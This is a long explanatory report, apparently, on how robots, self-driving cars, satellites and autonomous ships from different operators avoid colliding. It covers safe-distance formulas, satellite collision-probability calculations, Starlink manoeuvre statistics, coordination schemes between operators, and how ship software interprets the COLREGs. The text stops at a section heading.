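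Worst-case methods fail if the assumed limits are wrong, and operators often don't know the limits of a rival's vehicle. More often, these methods are too cautious. In a crowd of one person per square metre, pedestrians who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could reach every spot around a robot within a second, so a robot that must avoid every place where someone might be has nowhere to go. Orbits are much emptier, but operators have to forecast much further ahead. If a satellite might speed up or slow down by 10 centimetres per second, twelve hours later it could be anywhere along about 26 kilometres of its path. Avoiding that entire stretch for every manoeuvrable neighbour would require many unnecessary manoeuvres.

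Robotics researchers call the resulting paralysis the *freezing robot problem*. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how, in complex enough surroundings, a planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They showed that better forecasts of where people will walk would do little to fix this, because a dense enough crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot, even with a perfect forecast of where everyone would walk in its absence. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that predicts each person separately leaves this out.

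Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, solved the freezing problem with a planner that models people and the robot as jointly avoiding each other. This brings back the assumption of cooperation. The assumption is reasonable for pedestrians, who usually step aside, but a vehicle whose software expects everyone else to move might not give way. Stopping is also a poor last resort for ships and satellites, because a stationary ship can still block a strait and a satellite can't stop.

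### Assuming reasonable limits

A planner can be less cautious if it prepares only for behaviour within reasonable limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), proposed for self-driving cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), turns this idea into formulas. On a road where one car follows another, the rear car is responsible for keeping a safe distance. The minimum is

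*d* = v_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (v_r + ρ*a*)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at up to *a* during that time and then braking at b_min or harder. It also allows for the front car braking at up to b_max.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers at most 21 metres while reacting and reaches at most 22 m/s. It then needs at most 60.5 metres to brake to a stop. The front car needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

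If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, and the safe distance should have been 61.5 metres. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s even though its software followed the formula. Reaction time matters even more. If the rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react, the distance should have been about 73 metres.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. Whoever failed to respond as the rules require is to blame. But in the example with the harder-braking front car, the two makers could disagree about blame, because it depends on whose figure for maximum braking is used.

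The need for shared figures is clearer when two cars drive towards each other in one lane. Both are responsible for stopping, and the version in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses one reaction time and one acceleration limit for both cars. With the same speeds and limits as before, each car needs up to 81.5 metres to stop, so both should start responding when they are 163 metres apart. If each company plans for its own car to brake at 4 m/s² but assumes the other company's car will brake at 8 m/s², each expects the other car to need only about 51 metres, so both wait until they are about 133 metres apart. In the worst case, they collide while each is still moving at 11 m/s. *Slow Down, Move Over* gives formal safety proofs for both driving situations, but the proofs apply only if the cars keep to the assumed limits.

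RSS is therefore partly an agreement, because drivers must use compatible figures for reaction time and braking, even though they don't have to agree on every move. The planning times that OneWeb and SpaceX used in 2021 were incompatible in much the same way. A single braking figure would be hard to set at sea because a patrol boat can stop far more quickly than a tanker.

### Working out the other agent's choice

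Sometimes an agent has an action that works whatever the other agent does, and it can simply take it. Qi and colleagues call this a robust action. In a head-on meeting there may be none. For these cases they designed the *opinion-guided strategy*, which delays the choice until the other vehicle's movement gives a clue. The steps are as follows:

1. The agent starts with a list of joint outcomes that both sides would accept. For two robots and two charging bays, these are "I go left and you go right" and the reverse.
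2. It sorts each side's possible actions into two groups, labelled +1 and −1, and records whether the two labels should match or differ. For the charging bays, they should differ.
3. It keeps a number *z*, called its opinion, which shows how far it leans towards one group or the other. With no prior preference, this starts near zero.
4. It estimates the other agent's opinion by comparing the other vehicle's movement with what each possible manoeuvre would look like.
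5. It keeps updating its own opinion in response to this estimate.
6. After a set interval, it chooses an action from the group that matches the sign of *z*. It repeats the process at the next decision.

In the simplest case, the update in step 5 follows the equation

d*z*_A/d*t* = −*d z*_A + ρ tanh(κ(*z*_A + γ*z*_B)),

where *z*_B is A's estimate of B's opinion. In this equation, *d*, ρ and κ are positive settings chosen by the designer, and ρ is no longer a reaction time. The first term pulls A's opinion back towards zero. The second pushes it towards one side or the other, with tanh limiting the strength of the push. The value of γ is +1 if the labels should match and −1 if they should differ.

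If ρ is greater than *d*/(2κ), indecision is unstable and even a tiny difference between the agents' opinions will grow. In Qi and colleagues' charging-bay example, ρ, *d* and κ all equal 3, and a difference of 0.0001 grows to about 0.17 in half a unit of time. This allows identical robots to choose different bays, since in practice their positions and measurements are never exactly the same. If the other agent has already decided, its opinion stays fixed and the first agent's opinion adjusts to fit.

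Qi and colleagues tested the strategy in three simulated settings. In the first, a car had to merge onto a single-lane road as another car approached. It did so safely in all 100 trials against cars that kept to a randomly chosen speed, and in all 100 against cars that used the same strategy with random preferences. In the second, two robot arms had to move cubes across a shared table without getting in each other's way. Using the strategy, they succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 when one arm always had priority and 3 of 20 when neither arm responded to the other.

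The third setting was a narrow street where one car had to pull aside. Qi and colleagues paired four strategies and ran each pairing 100 times. Two of the strategies always followed a fixed plan for which car gives way. These are called plan A and plan B here. A third gave priority to the car closer to the narrow stretch. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| First car | Second car: plan A | Second car: plan B | Second car: closer car first | Second car: opinion-guided |
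|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| **Plan B** | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| **Closer car first** | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| **Opinion-guided** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two cars that both gave priority to the closer car still failed in 24% of runs. When they were almost equally close, noise and delays gave them different answers about which was closer. Sharing a rule is not enough if each agent applies it to its own measurements. Two satellite operators could have the same problem with a rule based on the probability of collision, because they would compute it from different tracking data.

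The opinion-guided strategy never failed in these pairings, but Qi and colleagues designed all four strategies, and every car was willing to accept one of the two solutions. The guarantee requires both agents to have the same list of acceptable outcomes in step 1. A drone that expects the other to pass left or right might misread one that climbs instead. The analysis covers only two agents choosing between two options. In a simulation with ten cars, all reached their destinations, but each was assumed to meet only one other at a time.

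Qi and colleagues exclude hostile agents because they consider them rare in ordinary traffic. The strategy also needs enough time for each agent to see the other's movement and respond before either has to commit. Cars and drones can observe each other almost continuously, but satellites often can't. Between rivals, a tentative move to test the other side's reaction could itself cause alarm.

Keeping several options open can also help robots that communicate with each other. In *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (Gonzales, Oh and Moore, 2025), each robot shared its possible plans, and a central program picked the best compatible combination. A small real car and two virtual ones avoided collisions in eight of ten trials when each had two plans, but in only one of ten when each had a single plan. These robots were on the same team, however,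 and different operators would first have to agree on a message format and on who runs the central program.

### Learned policies and unfamiliar partners

A learned policy can avoid others in ways nobody specified, but it may also come to depend on partners like itself. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, trained a neural network on examples of four robots avoiding each other. Each robot observes only its nearest neighbour, but all the robots exchange short messages. The network learned to write and interpret these messages during training, without predefined meanings, and every robot runs the same network.

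The examples came from CADRL, an earlier learned policy that receives the state of every robot. Koirala and Campbell compared the two, along with simpler networks trained to copy the examples. They repeated the tests with two of the four robots ignoring the others and heading straight for their goals. The table shows the share of robots that reached their goals without colliding, with the collision rate in brackets.

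| Policy | All four robots cooperate | Two robots ignore the others |
|---|---|---|
| CADRL, which sees every robot | 100% (0%) | 90% (5%) |
| Koirala and Campbell's network, with messages | 97% (3%) | 80% (19%) |
| Simpler copying network, with messages | 79% (21%) | 70% (30%) |
| Simpler copying network, without messages | 62% (38%) | 56% (44%) |

Koirala and Campbell take the 80% as a sign of robustness, and their network did better than the simpler ones. But its collision rate rose from 3% to 19%, while CADRL's rose only to 5%, possibly because CADRL could observe the uncooperative robots directly, whereas the new network relied on messages to learn about all but the nearest robot. Without communication, a version of the network succeeded only 31% of the time even when every robot cooperated. The averages come from just ten scenarios and four random seeds, so small differences are weak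 evidence.

Losing messages part of the time did less damage. In the examples shown, the robots still reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of the run, because each could continue with its previous plan. At 95%, only one robot completed the task. Four small physical robots also swapped places using the policy trained in simulation. An unfamiliar agent would present a different problem from a lost connection, because it might never send a message that the network could interpret, or might send one that meant something else.

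The two uncooperative robots are the closest these tests come to robots from another operator, but they ignore the other robots, which makes them fairly predictable and easier to plan around. A robot trained by another company would also try to avoid the collision, and might dodge to the same side. Koirala and Campbell did not pair their network with separately trained policies, so their results don't show how it would perform in that case.

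## How satellites avoid one another

Satellite operators can't watch each other's satellites continuously, so they rely on forecasts of where everything will be and on some arrangement for deciding which satellite moves.

### From tracking to burn

Operators call a predicted close approach a *conjunction*. Suppose a Starlink satellite has one with another company's satellite in two days. Radars and telescopes on the ground observe each satellite a few times a day, and analysts predict its path between observations with a model of gravity, air drag and the pressure of sunlight. This predicted path is called an *ephemeris*. It should come with a *covariance*, a measure of how uncertain the predicted position and velocity are in each direction. The uncertainty is usually greatest along the direction of travel, because small errors in the estimated drag add up there.

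The next step is screening, which the US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron carries out every eight hours. Using the ephemerides that operators submit, the squadron moves an imaginary box along each satellite's predicted path and lists every catalogued object that enters it. For each object, it sends the operator a warning, called a conjunction data message, with both objects' predicted positions and covariances at their closest approach.

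*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes what a Starlink satellite does with these messages. The paper, by engineers from NASA, SpaceX and other organisations, explains that the box is made very large so that the messages cover everything nearby, including objects that would matter only if the satellite changed course. With this information on board, the satellite can check a possible manoeuvre without asking the ground.

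About every ten minutes, the satellite recalculates its position and looks 48 hours ahead. Its software can revise routine manoeuvres until 12 hours beforehand, after which only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan. If a pass looks too risky, the software tries other paths until it finds one that is safe from all known objects. The satellite then fires its thruster and sends the new path to the ground when it next can.

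The burn only lowers the estimated probability of a collision, which is why *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) calls it a "risk-reduction maneuver."

### How to calculate a probability of collision

Two satellites on crossing orbits pass each other so quickly that their paths are almost straight lines during the encounter. This allows a simple calculation in a plane at right angles to their relative motion. Let *d* be the predicted distance between the satellites' centres as they pass, and let *R* be the sum of their radii, so that they collide if the true distance is less than *R*. Let σ be the standard deviation of their combined position uncertainty.

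If the errors follow a normal distribution that is equally wide in every direction on the surface, the probability density at the point where the satellites would meet is exp(−*d*²/2σ²) / (2πσ²). Multiplying this by the area of the target, π*R*², gives

Pc ≈ (*R*²/2σ²) · exp(−*d*²/2σ²).

The approximation also requires *R* to be much smaller than σ, so that the density barely changes across the target. Real covariances are usually stretched in one direction, so operators' software uses a fuller calculation. The formula doesn't apply to a spacecraft that deliberately stays near another for hours.

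With *R* = 10 m, σ = 200 m and *d* = 500 m, the collision probability is about 5.5 in 100,000. An operator that acts at the common threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not move its satellite, but a Starlink satellite would move, because the risk is about 180 times its threshold of 3 in 10 million.

The answer depends heavily on σ. The table keeps the predicted distance at 500 metres and changes only the uncertainty.

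| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Move at 1 in 10,000? | Move at 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 in 100 million | No | No |
| 200 m | 5.5 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| 350 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 4.4 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| 15,000 m | 2 in 10 million | No | No |

The probability is low in the first row because good tracking shows that the satellites will miss each other, and low in the last row because the tracking is so poor that the satellites could be almost anywhere. An operator that looks only at a low probability can't tell whether the satellites are safe or just poorly tracked.

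Wrong covariances do similar damage. In its July 2026 report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX complains that some operators publish covariances that are far too optimistic. If an operator states an uncertainty of 100 metres when the true figure is 350, anyone using its data will underestimate the risk in this example by a factor of about 8,000.

Experts can also disagree about how likely a collision is. *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* (Silverstein, 2023) describes a close approach in April 2021 between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket stage. The European Union's tracking service put the chance of collision at 1 in 5, while other analysts put it at 1 in 50. Neither object could maneuver, and they missed each other. If the operators of two active satellites disagreed this much, they might have trouble agreeing on a plan.

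### When both satellites move

In the 500-metre example, suppose the other satellite is directly above the Starlink satellite at closest approach. If both rise by 1,000 metres, the gap is still 500 metres.

If the upper satellite rises by 1,000 metres and the lower one by 1,500, the predicted gap is zero and the probability of collision is about 1 in 800, 23 times higher than if neither had moved. Either manoeuvre alone would have been safe, leaving a gap of 1,500 metres if only the upper satellite had moved, or 1,000 metres if only the lower one had.

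Operators can prevent this by sharing their plans, but the usual screening is too slow for automated fleets. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) explains that an operator has to allow 16 hours for others to learn of a planned manoeuvre, because the plan might miss one eight-hourly screening and have to wait for the next. Starlink satellites in their working orbits typically make a planned manoeuvre within about five hours of deciding on it. If another fleet works as quickly, a satellite from each may have moved before either operator learns of the other's plan.

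Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two such fleets cannot safely resolve a conjunction under the existing system. Making one fleet responsible for all avoidance isn't enough, because the other might make a routine manoeuvre to hold its position at the same time.

They say that a very similar situation led to the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because Cosmos 2251 had stopped working years earlier and couldn't have moved out of the way. The collision is therefore evidence about poor information rather than about two satellites manoeuvring into each other.

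### Starlink's manoeuvres

SpaceX reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. The earlier figures in the table come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026).

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
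| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The count quadrupled as the fleet grew and SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, so the increase doesn't mean that orbits became four times as dangerous. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* reports that SpaceX lowered the threshold over several years from about 1 in 100,000 to 5 in a million, then to 1 in a million, and then to the present level. With a lower threshold, satellites manoeuvre more often even if traffic stays the same. In the latest period, SpaceX's first-generation satellites averaged 36 manoeuvres each per year and its second-generation satellites 46.

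These figures come from the operator, but outsiders can partly check them because public tracking data shows when satellites shift their orbits. *Starlink Constellation* (2026) detected movements in five major groups of Starlink orbits and attributed 74.6% of them to collision avoidance, or about 197 a day. SpaceX reported about 275 a day for the whole constellation over a comparable period. The two figures are compatible because the study covered only part of the fleet. However, it counted a movement as avoidance if the satellite had a risky enough conjunction within a day of it, so some routine movements may have been included by coincidence.

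SpaceX counted fewer than 20 manoeuvres by other operators outside special agreements, but this is weak evidence of how willing they were to move. Many of the objects that Starlink avoided may have been unable to manoeuvre, and SpaceX doesn't count these separately. It does list the ten satellites that it avoided most often, which together account for 13,541 manoeuvres. Four belong to the imaging company Satellogic. The first on the list, Tiantie Keji, belongs to a Chinese operator and caused 1,809 manoeuvres, about ten a day.

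SpaceX also reports 22 cases in which a satellite didn't reduce the risk to its target level. They had these causes:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar predictions, mainly for objects drifting without propulsion | 12 |
| New satellites that entered Starlink's orbits without enough screening | 5 |
| An outage of Space-Track.org, the US military site that distributes the warnings | 3 |
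| A manoeuvring satellite, HydroGNSS-2, with an inaccurate ephemeris | 1 |
| A manoeuvring Russian satellite with no published ephemeris | 1 |

Five of the radar cases involved one object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an elongated orbit. None of the 22 cases involved two satellites maneuvering into each other's path. That is reassuring, but other satellites so rarely move to avoid Starlink satellites that there were few opportunities for this to happen. The record would be more informative if a second large fleet with similar automation flew in the same orbits.

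### The gap after a launch

Three of the five failures with new satellites involved the CAS Space launch of December 2025, which led to SpaceX's public complaint about a pass at 200 metres. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites* identifies the Starlink satellite as Starlink-6079. McDowell, the astronomer who reconstructed the Chinese space station encounter, found a matching close pass in US Space Force data. Particle.news' *Starlink Says Chinese Payload Passed 200 Meters From Its Satellite* reports that it happened over the eastern Pacific on 12 December, at an altitude of about 560 km, and that the other object's catalogue number is 67001. SpaceX doesn't say whether this pass was one of the three failures.

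The two companies were mostly talking about different stages of the flight. CAS Space defended its choice of launch window, while SpaceX complained that nobody shared the new satellites' paths afterwards. Required launch screening ends soon after lift-off, and the US military can't routinely screen new satellites until it has catalogued them. SpaceX says this gap in screening lasts between one day and several weeks, and the pass came about two days after launch.

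Operators can narrow the gap themselves. SpaceX releases its satellites at an average altitude of about 300 km, where there is little traffic, and arranges temporary catalogue numbers before launch so that it can share ephemerides within hours. Companies that launch on someone else's rocket have less control over where their satellites start. They could still arrange the numbers and share their data, but many don't.

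### Deciding who moves

Operators have no right-of-way rules to follow, so they usually phone or email each other about a dangerous conjunction. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) cites the 2019 encounter between ESA's Aeolus and a Starlink satellite as an example of how fragile this arrangement is. SpaceX said at the time that the estimated risk was about 1 in 50,000 when the two teams last exchanged emails. The estimate then rose above the usual threshold, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its on-call operator from seeing the later messages.

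OneWeb and SpaceX did communicate in 2021 but still disagreed about whether the risk had justified a manoeuvre. Both could have reported their calculations honestly. As tracking improves before a close approach, σ shrinks, and in the 500-metre example a fall in σ from 350 to 100 metres reduces the collision probability from 1.5 in 10,000 to 2 in 100 million. An operator that needs a long time to prepare a manoeuvre has to act on the earlier, higher probability.

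If the same operator always moves, the two sides don't have to negotiate each time. According to The Space Review, SpaceX told the regulator in August 2021 that it took responsibility by default in conjunctions between Starlink satellites and those of other operators. Under a formal agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres between the two fleets, and NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and then sticks to them. Hejduk and colleagues call the arrangement effective, but it puts all the work on one operator and prevents the other from changing its plans quickly. They doubt that it would suit several large automated fleets.

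Satellites that climb or descend through Starlink's orbits usually follow a different arrangement, which SpaceX calls *time-domain deconfliction*. The passing satellite is responsible for moving until a set time before the closest approach, when the Starlink satellite takes over. If the handover is set at 24 hours, the passing satellite's operator can move it at any time until then. If the operator does nothing, or the burn falls short, the Starlink satellite can still move.

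Having the two satellites act at different times solves the symmetry problem that leaves identical robots stuck. It also gives a slow operator the early period and a fast one the late period, which would have suited OneWeb and SpaceX in 2021. The operators don't have to discuss every conjunction, but they have to agree on the handover time, and the second satellite needs to know what the first has done.

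### Automated negotiation between Starling and Starlink

NASA's Starling satellites were due to fly in the middle of Starlink's orbits. The launch company agreed to release Starling somewhat higher, but close approaches to Starlink satellites still occurred, mostly below the usual threshold for action. NASA and SpaceX used the opportunity to develop a faster way of coordinating, which they tested in an extended mission called Starling 1.5.

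The system's central computer, on the ground, holds the latest planned path of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new path, the computer compares it with all the others and is meant to return the results within a minute.

The designers first considered accepting only paths with no risky conjunctions, so an operator whose path failed the check would have to find another. The burden would then fall on whoever happened to submit next. If a solar storm thickened the upper atmosphere and changed every satellite's drag, two satellites with previously safe paths might now be at risk of colliding, and the first operator to update its forecast would have to move. Operators could avoid moving by updating less often, which would make everyone's information worse.

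Hejduk and colleagues also rejected a central authority that would assign each manoeuvre. Operators would have had to disclose private details of their satellites, and the researchers saw no realistic prospect of all countries submitting to one authority. The authority also could not have forced an operator to obey.

The chosen design works more like a shared noticeboard. Each risky conjunction starts with the status "none", meaning that neither operator has taken a position. An operator can mark it "claimed" to promise that it will soon submit a new, safe path. The other operator should avoid changing course in the meantime. An operator can also mark the conjunction "refused", perhaps because its satellite has no working thruster, because too little time is left or because it considers the risk acceptable. The other operator then knows that it has to act. Licensing authorities can inspect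 the record later to see who moved.

When claims are voluntary, an operator that can commit later can leave the other to move. If one operator has to commit 24 hours before the closest approach and the other can wait until 12 hours before, the second could always hold back until the first gave in and moved. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to licensing authorities to write guidance on sharing the work fairly.

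In the live test, Starling claimed responsibility and moved. NASA's Roger Hunter called the test the first demonstration of such a system between two different types of spacecraft, in *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*, an article carried by ISS Tracker. The danger was artificial. The plan was to set the threshold for action far below the usual level, have people standing by with kill switches and handle any serious conjunction by hand. NASA's *What is Starling*, revised in March 2026, describes the encounter as a "conjunction simulation test". NASA doesn't say how many conjunctions the two fleets handled or how often the procedure failed, so the test shows that automated negotiation is feasible but not how reliable it is.

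### What faster tracking can replace

When the other operator doesn't take part in any such system, the next best option is to detect its manoeuvres quickly. SpaceX built Stargaze for this. Starlink satellites carry about 30,000 star trackers, small cameras used to determine which way a satellite is facing from the stars. The cameras also detect other objects passing through their view, about 30 million times a day. SpaceX uses these sightings to calculate the objects' orbits and issues warnings within minutes.

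SpaceX opened the service to outside operators free of charge on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews (2026). In return, those operators must submit their own ephemerides, including planned manoeuvres. This gives them a reason to share their data, and no regulator has given them one. It also gives SpaceX, the company with the most satellites, these operators' plans.

Stargaze can remove much of the wait between radar observations, but it can't detect a manoeuvre before it happens. In the 60-metre pass of late 2025, SpaceX had five hours' warning and planned its response within one. If the other satellite had manoeuvred only an hour before the pass, the same response time would have left no time to carry out the plan. SpaceX says that operators' own ephemerides remain the best source, since only the operator knows what its satellite will do next.

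The service also covers only the lower part of low Earth orbit. A US government expert told Breaking Defense that the star trackers "aren't telescopes" (*SpaceX unveils 'Stargaze' space tracking system*, 2026). In the same article, Richard DalBello, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, welcomed Stargaze but argued that traffic coordination needs a public system that isn't tied to one operator's interests. That office runs such a system, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which the Trump administration proposed to cancel in its 2026 budget request. The system continued, and by August 2026 it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites.

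### Is a probability enough to justify a manoeuvre?

That last figure comes from Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, who objects to software that moves a satellite just because the collision probability has crossed a threshold. Oktenli argues that the probability is an estimate, whereas a manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts work, alters future conjunctions and may surprise another operator. Two encounters with the same probability may call for different responses if one involves old data, a crewed spacecraft or another satellite that might also move. The table above supports this, since the probability is nearly the same for uncertainties of 200 metres and 1,000 metres, although the tracking quality is very different.

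Oktenli proposes separating the evidence about a conjunction, the decision about what to do and the authority to do it. An operator would authorise small, reversible manoeuvres in advance. Larger manoeuvres, or any made when the other side's intentions are unclear, would need stronger evidence, coordination or a person's approval. If the data became outdated or communication failed, the software would have less authority to act.

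The case for fast, automated avoidance is strong. No human team could properly examine every manoeuvre when one happens every 76 seconds. The satellite analyst Dan Oltrogge, quoted by Payload, said that recent incursions by Chinese spacecraft into Starlink's orbits "would be unmanageable were it not for automation". SpaceX says it might not have avoided the 60-metre pass if it had needed human approval.

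Oktenli accepts most of this and doesn't want a person to approve every small correction. The disagreement is about cases like the 60-metre pass, where there was no shared ephemeris and the other satellite might have moved again. Oktenli would narrow the software's authority in these conditions. But withholding permission is also risky, because a satellite that isn't allowed to act keeps moving towards the danger. Oktenli would therefore let the software carry out the safest response that its operator approved beforehand for poor data. That seems workable, but whoever writes the list of approved responses would have to make the hard judgement before knowing who the other operator is.

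Oktenli also warns that one fleet's manoeuvre can make another fleet's forecast wrong and trigger a further manoeuvre. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) offers some theoretical support for this within a single fleet. It inferred Starlink's avoidance policy from tracking data and found that the policy consistently broke a mathematical condition for stability, mainly because it reacted so strongly to the spacing between satellites. The inferred policy may differ from the real one, and SpaceX has since changed its threshold. The result justifies testing how fleets affect each other, but it is not evidence that a runaway chain of manoeuvres is under way.

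### How long the satellites could go without moving

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* cites a calculation that, if satellites stopped manoeuvring and there were no air drag, two catalogued objects would pass within a kilometre of each other every 44 seconds on average. In 2018 the interval was more than ten times longer.

The *CRASH Clock* estimates the expected time until a major collision if every spacecraft in low Earth orbit lost the ability to manoeuvre at once. FODNews reports that researchers introduced it in *Acta Astronautica*, and that the estimate fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 2.5 days in May 2026.

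A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The chance of a pass within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so passes within 10 metres should be 10,000 times rarer than passes within a kilometre. If a pass within a kilometre happens every 44 seconds, one within 10 metres should happen about every five days. Using 15 metres instead gives a little over two days. The clock's value therefore depends strongly on the satellite size the researchers assume, though its steep fall since 2018 doesn't.

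The clock is best read as a measure of how much now depends on avoidance working every day, although its name also misleadingly suggests a countdown. If all satellites lost control and collisions then happened at random, with an average wait of 2.5 days, the chance of one within the first day would be about 33%, compared with 0.6% when the average wait was 164 days. The clock doesn't measure how likely such a total loss of control is, and a failure that disabled only one fleet would leave the others able to dodge.

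### Missing contacts and the part of the UN

Avoiding a collision often depends on knowing whom to call. Operators don't have to register their satellites or contact details with a screening authority, and SpaceX says that many don't keep them up to date. When SpaceX faces a risky conjunction and can't find the other operator, it tries to make contact another way and, if that fails, moves its own satellite. It can do this because its satellites have the fuel and software for frequent manoeuvres. Two small operators who couldn't reach each other might both wait or both move.

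Silverstein points out that a lack of communication can also cause suspicion. An operator may move its satellite before its neighbours have noticed any risk, and if it has no channel for explaining the move, they may have to guess at the reason. He recommends that governments use their licensing process to collect the information a contact network would need. The European Union already has a portal through which more than 190 operators can coordinate.

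The United Nations has voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which member states agreed in 2019. Under them, governments and operators should exchange contact details and check for conjunctions throughout a flight. The UN also circulates complaints between governments, but it doesn't track satellites, issue warnings or decide who moves. When it circulated China's complaint about Starlink in 2021, the encounters were already months old. The American reply referred to "established emergency collision criteria", and The Space Review asked how close a satellite has to come to meet them. The UN guidelines don't set such a distance or specify which of two satellites should give way.

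## How self-steering vessels apply rules written for people

At sea, unlike in orbit, an international rule settles which of two vessels should move. The COLREGs divide most meetings between engine-driven ships in sight of each other into three types:

- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses each turn right, so that they pass left side to left side.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The ship that has the other on its own right keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead of the other.
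- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** The overtaking ship keeps clear until it is well past. A ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, which is the direction straight out to the side.

When two ships' paths cross or one ship overtakes another, the ship that must keep clear is the *give-way vessel*, and the other is the *stand-on vessel*. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action", while Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed. Under Rule 8, a ship taking any avoiding action should act in ample time, make a change large enough for the other ship to notice, avoid a string of small changes and pass at a safe distance.

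Rule 14 of the COLREGs gives ships meeting head-on the convention that the two drones lacked. In crossing and overtaking, the rules give each ship a different duty, which keeps two identical ships from both waiting. But the ships still have to agree on which type of meeting they are in and roughly when their duties begin, and the COLREGs leave much of that to the judgement of trained officers.

### Numbers for "early" and "safe"

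A collision-avoidance program starts from the same two quantities as an officer reading a radar display. Let *p* be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and *w* its relative velocity. If both ships keep their course and speed, they will be closest after a time

*t* = −(*p* · *w*) / |*w*|²

and the distance between them will then be |*p* + *wt*|. The COLREGs don't specify how small either number has to be before a ship must act, so the developer has to choose.

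Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023), in *COLREG 2*, compared the choices behind two programs. AIM, which the marine technology company Wärtsilä is still developing, suggests manoeuvres to human officers and can also steer simulated ships by itself. SEAMADE's SHIPMAN is a simulator with its own rules for avoiding collisions. Both depend on settings that people choose, though Wärtsilä doesn't publish AIM's algorithm. The table shows typical settings, with distances in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1,852 metres).

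| Words in the COLREGs | AIM | SHIPMAN |
|---|---|---|
| "Early", "in ample time" | Acts 12 minutes before the closest approach | Acts at 30 ship lengths when crossing or overtaking, and at 40 when head-on |
| "Safe distance" | Keeps other ships out of a lopsided zone, such as 0.37 miles ahead, 0.27 to the right, 0.18 to the left and 0.09 behind | Passes 5 ship lengths behind when crossing, and 20 to 25 ship widths to the side otherwise |
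| "Substantial", "readily apparent" | Turns far enough to keep the zone clear | Points behind the other ship when crossing, and turns 10° when overtaking |

Suppose a 169-metre container ship at 20 knots must give way to a tanker crossing at right angles at 14.5 knots. They approach each other at about 25 knots. With AIM's setting, the container ship would turn when the tanker is about 4.9 miles away. With SHIPMAN's, it would turn at about 2.7 miles, more than five minutes later. Either turn could count as early. But if the container ship uses SHIPMAN's setting and the tanker's software is set for a turn 12 minutes before collision, the software will detect no response for five minutes and may treat the container ship as failing to give way.

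Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 days of ships' position broadcasts in Norwegian waters. On average, ships acted 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 1.2 kilometres apart, but both figures varied too widely to give a single right number for either.

Changing one setting can also produce a different kind of manoeuvre. In a simulated three-ship meeting near the Danish island of Anholt, Weber and colleagues set AIM to respond 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes before the closest approach. The later responses differed from the earlier ones in more than sharpness, so an observer who didn't know the setting would have struggled to predict the ship's path.

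"Substantial" is also hard to code. An officer giving way in a crossing normally turns the ship to point behind the other vessel, so that at night the other crew sees a light of a different colour and knows the ship has turned. SHIPMAN copies this practice. AIM instead looks for a path that keeps its safety zone clear, and Weber and colleagues warn that the resulting turn may be too slight for the other ship to recognise.

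Some judgements may be impossible to express as numbers. Rule 2 requires officers to follow the ordinary practice of seamen and lets them depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. In one simulation, two ships met head-on, and one had shallow water to its right. With some settings AIM turned that ship left, against Rule 14, and with others it turned the ship right and shrank its safety zone. When the researchers added a stationary fishing boat, the ship passed only 260 metres from the shallows, which could be very dangerous in bad weather. A human officer on the other ship might have noticed the problem and made a wide turn early, leaving the ship near the shallows room to carry straight on.

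### Two readings of one crossing

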